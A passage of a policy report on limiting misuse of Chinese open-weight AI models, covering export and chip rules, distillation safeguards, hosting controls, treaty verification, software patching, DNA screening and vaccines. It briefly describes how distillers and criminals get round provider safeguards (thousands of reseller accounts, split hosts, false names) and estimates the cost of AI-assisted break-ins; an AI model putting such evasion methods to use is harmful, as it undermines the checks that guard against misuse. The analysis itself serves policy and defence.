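Treasury sanctions can go further and forbid Americans to do business with a company. Moonshot could lose American customers and licence fees, and an American cloud company might drop its models as a precaution. But the emergency law behind many sanctions does not allow controls on "informational materials". One litigant has argued that Fable falls under that exception, and a company that downloads free weights could make the same argument about them. Sanctions would therefore threaten Moonshot's income more clearly than they would stop people from using its published models.

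### Chips and rented computing power

Controls on chips mainly affect models nobody has trained yet. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, set out to close this gap in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

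The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or certain other countries. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

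Unnamed insiders quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects to put out major releases every 12 months or more, instead of every six, if it loses all its overseas computing. If a capability becomes possible at a random point between releases, the average wait for the next release is three months with a six-month interval and six months with a 12-month interval. The rule could therefore give defenders about three more months, unless another developer publishes first.

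The rule does not reach chips already in China, chips made there, or smuggled ones. It also does little against criminals who use existing models, because a gang that rents one server in Europe is neither a Chinese company nor a significant customer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will get around any single point of control and suggests combining limits on the computing used for training with controls on access to running models.

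### Distillation through a provider's service

A closed provider can slow its followers by spotting and blocking accounts that collect its model's answers for training, a practice called distillation. Some evidence suggests that this works. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times that size. If so, the safeguards set the company back less than the missed date suggests.

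Blocking accounts affects only developers that need a closed model's answers. Once one company has matched the closed model's capability and published the weights, others can distill the published model on their own machines, where no provider monitors their queries. The closed model provider's safeguards can therefore delay the first open-weight model with a given ability, but they do little to stop later ones. They also cost the provider money if it mistakes a large customer for a distiller and blocks it.

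The House Homeland Security Committee wants the government to penalize companies that illicitly extract capabilities from AI models. Penalties could deter a developer with assets or customers in the United States, but they would not apply to the users of a distilled model, who may not know how its developer made it.

### Companies that host or run models

A state can also regulate the companies that distribute weights or run them for customers. Lawfare mentions a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Large American sites and cloud companies would probably comply, but private copies, peer-to-peer networks and foreign hosts would remain. Hosts would also have to decide which modified versions count as Chinese. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

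A rule about customers' conduct avoids that problem. A host could verify anyone who rents a large amount of computing, keep basic records and close accounts used for attacks, whichever model the customer runs. Stout, who wants to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, thinks companies that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. Reddie cautions that this makes gatekeepers of strategic technology out of private firms, whose commercial interests don't always match the public's.

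Identity checks on downloads would do more damage than checks on large rentals of computing power. Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users, which would destroy open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Checks on large rentals would not restrict downloads, so anyone with suitable hardware, including a criminal, could still run a model privately.

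### Purchasing rules and the House report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their seven-month investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

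The chairs compare this with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

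The report makes 12 recommendations. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing those models systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. The chairs also want an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. The recommendations are not binding until Congress or an agency adopts them.

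Purchasing rules can protect a buyer from hidden flaws in a model and from depending on a supplier that may change its terms. A bill of materials would also help a company find every product that contains a faulty model. These are good reasons to control which models a power station uses, but such controls have little effect on which models criminals use. An American open-weight model would help attackers as much as an equally capable Chinese one.

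In the report's own example, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek at the banks would not have stopped the attacker from using it.

### Whether criminals still need someone else's machines

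The main objection to controls after release is that they bind people who obey the law. Suppose a ban ends 90 percent of a model's lawful use but only 10 percent of its criminal use. The ban is worthwhile only if criminal use does more than nine times as much harm as lawful use does good. Some lawful users are defenders, like the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in.

A ban on lawful use might still discourage future releases. Z.ai began publishing its models partly to enter the American market, so closing that market would remove one reason to publish. But the ban would also remove a reason to submit to American safety tests, and Chinese developers would still have customers elsewhere.

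A better reply from supporters of hosting controls is that criminals need machines as well as weights. This helps more against large operations than small ones. In November, renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. A server with eight of them has enough memory for Kimi K3 at half a byte per weight, and would cost about $1,400 a day or $41,000 a month. The operator of a large data centre has little reason to notice one such customer. Someone who needed 1,000 of these servers would pay $1.4 million a day and be much easier to spot.

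Many serious crimes need far less than that. AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 a run with GLM-5.2. If one attempt in ten succeeded, a successful break-in would cost about $460 in computing on average. An attacker could also split the work among several hosts or use false names, as the resellers did when they opened thousands of accounts with Anthropic.

Smaller models weaken the reply further. Epoch AI found that models that can run on a home graphics card trail the frontier by a year at most. If that holds and large open-weight models trail the frontier by five months, criminals need expensive machines for a given ability for at most about seven months after a large open-weight model with that ability comes out. Hosting controls are most useful in that period, against people who want to attack thousands of targets at once with the newest models.

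These controls offer much less protection against a biological attack. Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen needs answers to a limited number of questions and does not have to run thousands of copies at once. A week on the eight-chip server would cost less than $10,000, and a host that does not read its customers' prompts would see nothing unusual.

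## International agreements and preparation for wider access

A state that stops its own developers from publishing a dangerous model protects people everywhere, including those in countries that did nothing. A developer in any other state can remove that protection by publishing an equivalent model. Governments can agree to prevent such releases together, or they can prepare for a time when anyone can use such a model.

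### When states would hold back together

In a hypothetical example, two states each have a company that could publish the same dangerous model. A state gains 10 in sales and influence if only its company publishes, and 5 if both companies do. One release causes the full harm in both states. The table shows the first state's result if the harm to each state is 6 and if it is 15.

| Harm to each state | First state's choice | Other state holds back | Other state publishes |
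|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hold back | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | Publish | +4 | −1 |
| 15 | Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| 15 | Publish | −5 | −10 |

If the harm is 6, each state does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both publish and end up with −1, although both would have had 0 by holding back. An agreement to hold back would last only if the penalty for publishing were more than 4. If the harm is 15, each state prefers to hold back as long as it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. With more states, each needs more confidence in the others. If five others could publish and the payoffs stayed the same, a state would have to be about 87 percent sure that each of them would hold back.

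States should therefore find it easiest to agree on the most dangerous models. Amodei suggested a similar starting point to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). He proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check one another's promises. But a ban on making weapons would not by itself stop a developer from publishing a model that helps someone else make them.

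The two governments also have to see the same danger. Beijing did not stop the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

China would also give up more than the United States under an agreement as long as most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin argues that American developers should build such models too, so that both governments would be limiting their own countries' models and Beijing would be less likely to suspect that the agreement was meant to hurt its industry. This could make talks easier, but it would also give more American companies a reason to lobby against any limit.

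### What an agreement would have to cover

Most open-weight models are harmless enough to leave alone, so an agreement would first need a shared way to identify the dangerous ones. Governments would have to agree in advance on which tests to run with a model's safeguards removed, and which results would rule out publication. The rules would also have to cover fine-tuned versions of models that are already public, because fine-tuning can make a model much better at hacking, as Z.ai showed with GLM-5.2.

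A promise not to publish weights achieves little if thieves can steal them, so each state would need to make its developers secure them. Countries without leading developers would want something in return for giving up downloadable models. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Cheap access to hosted models might satisfy some of these countries, but not those that want a model nobody else can switch off.

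### What inspectors could check

Training a leading model is hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days if each worked at 40 percent of its top speed. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the power and cooling equipment of a data centre that size, and sellers have records of where they shipped the chips.

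Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips are doing in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would periodically record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full account of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. A secret training run would leave fingerprints that the developer could not explain. If the run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, inspectors examining 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was involved.

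This works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are, and it gets harder as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 29,000 to about 1,100 in three years. Fine-tuning a published model takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so inspectors could easily miss it.

Copies are even harder to check, because the weights of even a very large model fit on a few disks. An inspector can confirm that a developer holds a set of weights but not that nobody else has a copy. A release is easy to notice, since the developer wants people to download the model, but by then it cannot be undone. By contrast, if arms inspectors find a forbidden missile, the other side can respond before anyone fires it.

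Governments would therefore have to rely on checks made before publication. Inspectors could learn that a large model was in training, attend its tests and examine how the developer stored the weights. Governments would still depend partly on trust. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

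### Steps taken in 2026

Chinese leaders have endorsed both openness and control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping said that China must encourage open source and openness. In his next point, he called for more awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster takes this as a sign that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. The speech does not commit China to allowing or forbidding any particular release.

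On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. According to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, the 1,324 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

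The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves. Their request was not about open weights, but any pause would have to include open-weight developers. If closed developers stopped for six months while open-weight developers five months behind carried on, the latter could catch up before the pause ended. They might take longer, since they learn partly by copying the leaders.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A quick warning that someone had stolen a dangerous model's weights could give defenders a few extra days. But neither government agreed to hold back a model,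 and the same week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to exchange standards for testing models with China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Shared tests would directly affect model releases. The agreement Bessent described afterwards was instead that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

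Britain hopes to bring in more countries when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" calling for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). So far the compact is only a proposal and commits nobody. Independent checks could cover a model before its release, but officials cannot intervene in copies on private machines.

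The G20 includes most of the countries with ambitious AI developers, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. In Shenzhen, Trump restated his opposition to global AI rules, so the Compact may have to begin with reporting and shared tests.

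Researchers have come closer to agreement on open weights than governments have. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance. The document calls for research on worst-case testing, filtered training data and ways to trace harmful models.

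The contributors say the Consensus is not a policy document, so it does not oblige their employers or governments to do anything. It could still make a later agreement easier, because governments cannot set a common limit until scientists have a common way to measure danger. The contributors also point out that competitors lose little by sharing such research. Hedlin compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

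### Restriction buys time

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, coined the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the period before a new ability becomes cheap and widely available. Stopping the spread forever would require increasingly intrusive control over computers, so she argues that governments should use the buffer to prepare. For hacking, the buffer has recently been about six months.

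*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three points at which society can intervene to reduce harm from AI: it can discourage harmful use, stop that use from causing damage, or limit the consequences of any damage. With AI-written scams, police can prosecute the scammers, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer, and an insurer can repay the victim. The last two measures work equally well whether the scammer used an open-weight model, a closed one or no model at all.

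Toner sees value in a temporary delay, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly oppose policies meant to create one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the information to detect a harmful request. The text of a scam email may look like ordinary marketing, for example, while an email provider can also see who sent it and to how many people. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting models concentrates power in a few companies whose failure would then affect everyone. Their case is strongest for scams and other harms that society can survive and learn from, and weakest for a first attack that kills millions.

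### Faster patching and early access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows that a head start can help defenders find many software flaws, but that fixing them takes longer. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Aspen Digital, part of the American think tank the Aspen Institute, reviewed the results that Anthropic published on 22 May 2026. A scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws, of which 1,587 proved to be real and serious. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 of these, and they had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

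The main obstacle is therefore now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them. If maintainers can fix 100 serious flaws a month and AI finds 500, they will have a backlog of 2,000 after a five-month delay. Doubling the number of fixes would still leave 1,500. Defenders need more people to check and repair software, and should start with the flaws that would do the most damage. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to rank flaws by whether attackers can reach them, are already exploiting them or could automate the attack, and by how much control they would gain.

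Fast repair matters most after a flaw becomes public. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers start exploiting a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, on average. For flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, the median time to a complete repair rose from 32 days to 43. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is so large that slow repairs clearly leave many systems exposed. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was about a third as long as the median repair.

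Early access also helps only those who can use it. An inexperienced person given all 23,019 reports could not pick out the 7 percent that mattered. Aspen Digital therefore wants CISA to provide training, worked examples and a catalogue of tools, including open-weight models. Aspen Digital also criticises the US government for prioritising restrictions on models over help for power stations, hospitals and other essential services. In July the government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, but it has not explained how the clearinghouse will check repairs or help organisations that cannot afford them.

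### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wanted to build a virus from a model's instructions would still need genetic material, and many laboratories buy theirs from companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Two non-profit organisations, SecureDNA and IBBIS, give away screening software, so most of the expense is staff time spent on suspicious orders.

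Companies can also update the screening fairly quickly. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers released improvements within months, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

Screening has to be nearly universal, however, because a buyer refused by most companies can still order from one that doesn't screen. In a test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 companies shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Governments could require screening and test compliance with similar orders. A screening requirement would be easier to enforce than a limit on copying weights, because a DNA company has premises, equipment and a licence to lose.

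### Vaccines and early detection

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days and gave a volunteer the first dose about nine weeks after publication. Britain approved a vaccine in December. Governments can shorten the work that follows design, mostly testing and manufacturing, by paying for factories and preparing clinical trials in advance.

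CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new virus. It asked donors for $3.5 billion for the five years from 2022. Covid-19 cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion. Even with only a 10 percent chance of another such pandemic in five years, the programme would pay for itself if it reduced the damage by about 0.2 percent.

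Earlier detection adds to that time. Laboratories can search sewage for the genetic material of unfamiliar viruses before doctors notice unusual cases. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak when it is a tenth as large gains about ten days.

### Who pays for defences

A company will pay to protect its own network, but many of the most useful defences also protect people who pay nothing. Suppose repairing a free program costs 100,000 and would save 1,000 companies 500 each. The repair is worth five times its cost, yet no company will pay for it alone. Similarly, a DNA company that screens its orders pays for a check that protects the public, and a vaccine factory kept ready for an emergency earns nothing in a normal year. Because of free riding, private deals will provide too few of these defences, just as they fail to stop a harmful release.

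A rich country can start developing defences before it has persuaded any other government, which gives them an advantage over restraint. The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed in 1983 that some public goods depend on the weakest contribution, as a dyke is only as good as its lowest stretch, while others depend on the best one. Restraint is the first kind, because one release is enough to undo it, while a software repair or a vaccine design is the second, because everyone can use it once a single country has paid for it. Every hospital still has to install the repair, however, and every country still needs doses.

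One way to pay is an advance market commitment, in which governments promise to buy a product that meets set criteria and pay only on delivery. Donors used a $1.5 billion commitment to bring pneumonia vaccines to poor countries. Hedlin proposes one worth tens of billions of dollars for American open-weight models that meet standards of performance and safety. It could reward developers for building safeguards that still work after release, but it would also pay for more capable models that criminals can download. Spending the money on virus detectors, vaccines and software repairs would be safer.

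### Attacks that outrun any defence

Some attacks would do most of their damage before even a well-prepared defence could respond. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, 1,000 cases would become 8 billion in 69 days, a month before CEPI's target for having a vaccine ready. Real epidemics slow down as people avoid one another and become immune, but many could still die before a vaccine was ready.

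Governments can put some protection in place before they know what an airborne virus is, such as stockpiled masks and better air filters in hospitals. In the first weeks of a pandemic, these measures help more than ones designed for a specific virus. They would reduce the spread but would not reach everyone, especially in poor countries. Preparation therefore cannot replace restraint by every state able to publish a model that could help start a pandemic.
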